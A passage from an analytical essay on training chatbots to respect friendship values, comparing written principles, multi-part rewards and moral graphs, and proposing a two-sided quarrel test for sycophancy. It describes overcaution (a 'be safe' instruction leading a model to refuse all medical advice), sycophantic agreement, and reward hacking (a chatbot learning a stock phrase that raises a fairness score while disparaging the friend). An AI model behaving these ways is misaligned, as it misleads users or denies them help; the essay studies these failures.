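*Full-Stack Alignment* objects to relying on written principles at all, and counts both constitutions and the Model Spec as "values-as-text". Suppose a model is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help the student learn, and explaining the ideas without the answers would be a compromise. The instruction doesn't settle which to choose, so the model falls back on patterns from its training. If someone adds "but be safe" to the instructions after an accident, the model may start refusing to give any medical advice.

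Ana's case is no easier, because "care" could mean comforting her, protecting her from a bad friend, or protecting the friendship. A model that tends to agree can interpret "care" in a way that supports agreement. Similarly, a grader's AI-written instructions for supportiveness were to reward replies that validate people's views.

The objection is strong against a bare list of virtues, but the paper exempts law from it because law has procedures for interpretation, precedents and defined roles. OpenAI has added some of these. It ranks its own rules above those of developers and users, and explains elsewhere that the Spec's preamble should settle ambiguous cases. It adds that models should follow this chain of command and not pursue the good of humanity on their own judgment, since the company would otherwise be ruling on morality very broadly. Worked examples serve partly as precedents. Mowshowitz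 finds the new version's examples weak because in many of them several considerations already support the same answer, so they don't teach the model how to handle hard cases.

A ranking of authorities determines whose instruction takes priority, but not what loyalty requires of a friend who forgot. A thick model of value also needs interpretation, because somebody has to judge whether a reply is "leaving room for her friend's side". If McDowell was right, no neutral description could replace that judgment, and every statement of a thick concept relies on a reader who understands its point. Here the reader is a language model, so how well it applies thick concepts matters more than how the company formats them.

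### Back to one number

Most of these proposals, like RLHF, also end in a comparison or a single score. A grader with a constitution picks the better reply, the moral graph rests on judgments that one value is wiser than another, and Echo-N1 combines its two components into one total. A critic could say that these methods start with a thick concept but still produce only a judgment of what is better.

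A thin score can still depend on the right things, as the argument about thin output showed. A grader who has to consider fairness will at least look for it, whereas a thumbs-up from Ana needn't depend on fairness at all. Separate judgments also leave a record. If the company finds that its chatbot has become unfair to absent friends, it can check whether the fairness scores failed to reflect this or warmth outweighed them, and correct whichever went wrong. A bare choice between responses wouldn't show which had happened. The company can also set a minimum fairness score, so that warmth can't make up for unfairness.

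This seems to me a good answer to the claim that the final number makes the rest pointless, but a weaker answer to the problem of hard training. The fairness score is also a proxy, and a chatbot may learn that "I'm sure she had her reasons, but" raises the score even when the rest of the reply disparages the friend. Three proxies are harder to exploit than one only if they don't share a weakness, and three scores from the same language model probably share one.

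### What would show that one works

The proposals are at very different stages.

| Proposal | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Written principles | In use at Anthropic and OpenAI, though OpenAI says its models fall short of them |
| Tests for emotional reliance | In use at OpenAI |
| Rewards with several components | In use, as at Meta; Echo-N1 applies them to empathy |
| *INTIMA* | Run once on four models from 2025 |
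| Moral graph | Tried on a sample of Americans, without training a chatbot on the result |
| Judgments made later | A promise by OpenAI to weigh long-term satisfaction |
| Thick models of value in general | Mostly theory |
| Evaluate, commensurate, decide | A sketch of how people decide |

Wide use shows that a method is practical, but not that it keeps more of friendship. To test that, researchers could write up real quarrels between friends twice, once from each side and with the same facts, and send the two versions to a chatbot in separate conversations. A chatbot that had learned to agree with the user would tell each friend that the other should apologise, while one that had learned what friends owe each other should give both of them compatible advice. The researchers would count how often the answers conflict, and ask people who know both friends whether the advice was good, because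 consistent advice can still be wrong about friendship.

They would do this for a chatbot trained on approval and for one trained with the new method, and then train both harder. If the first chatbot's answers conflicted more often as training continued, while the second's stayed consistent and its advice stayed good, the new method would have added something that approval lacks. If both got worse together, the thick words in the instructions would have made little difference.
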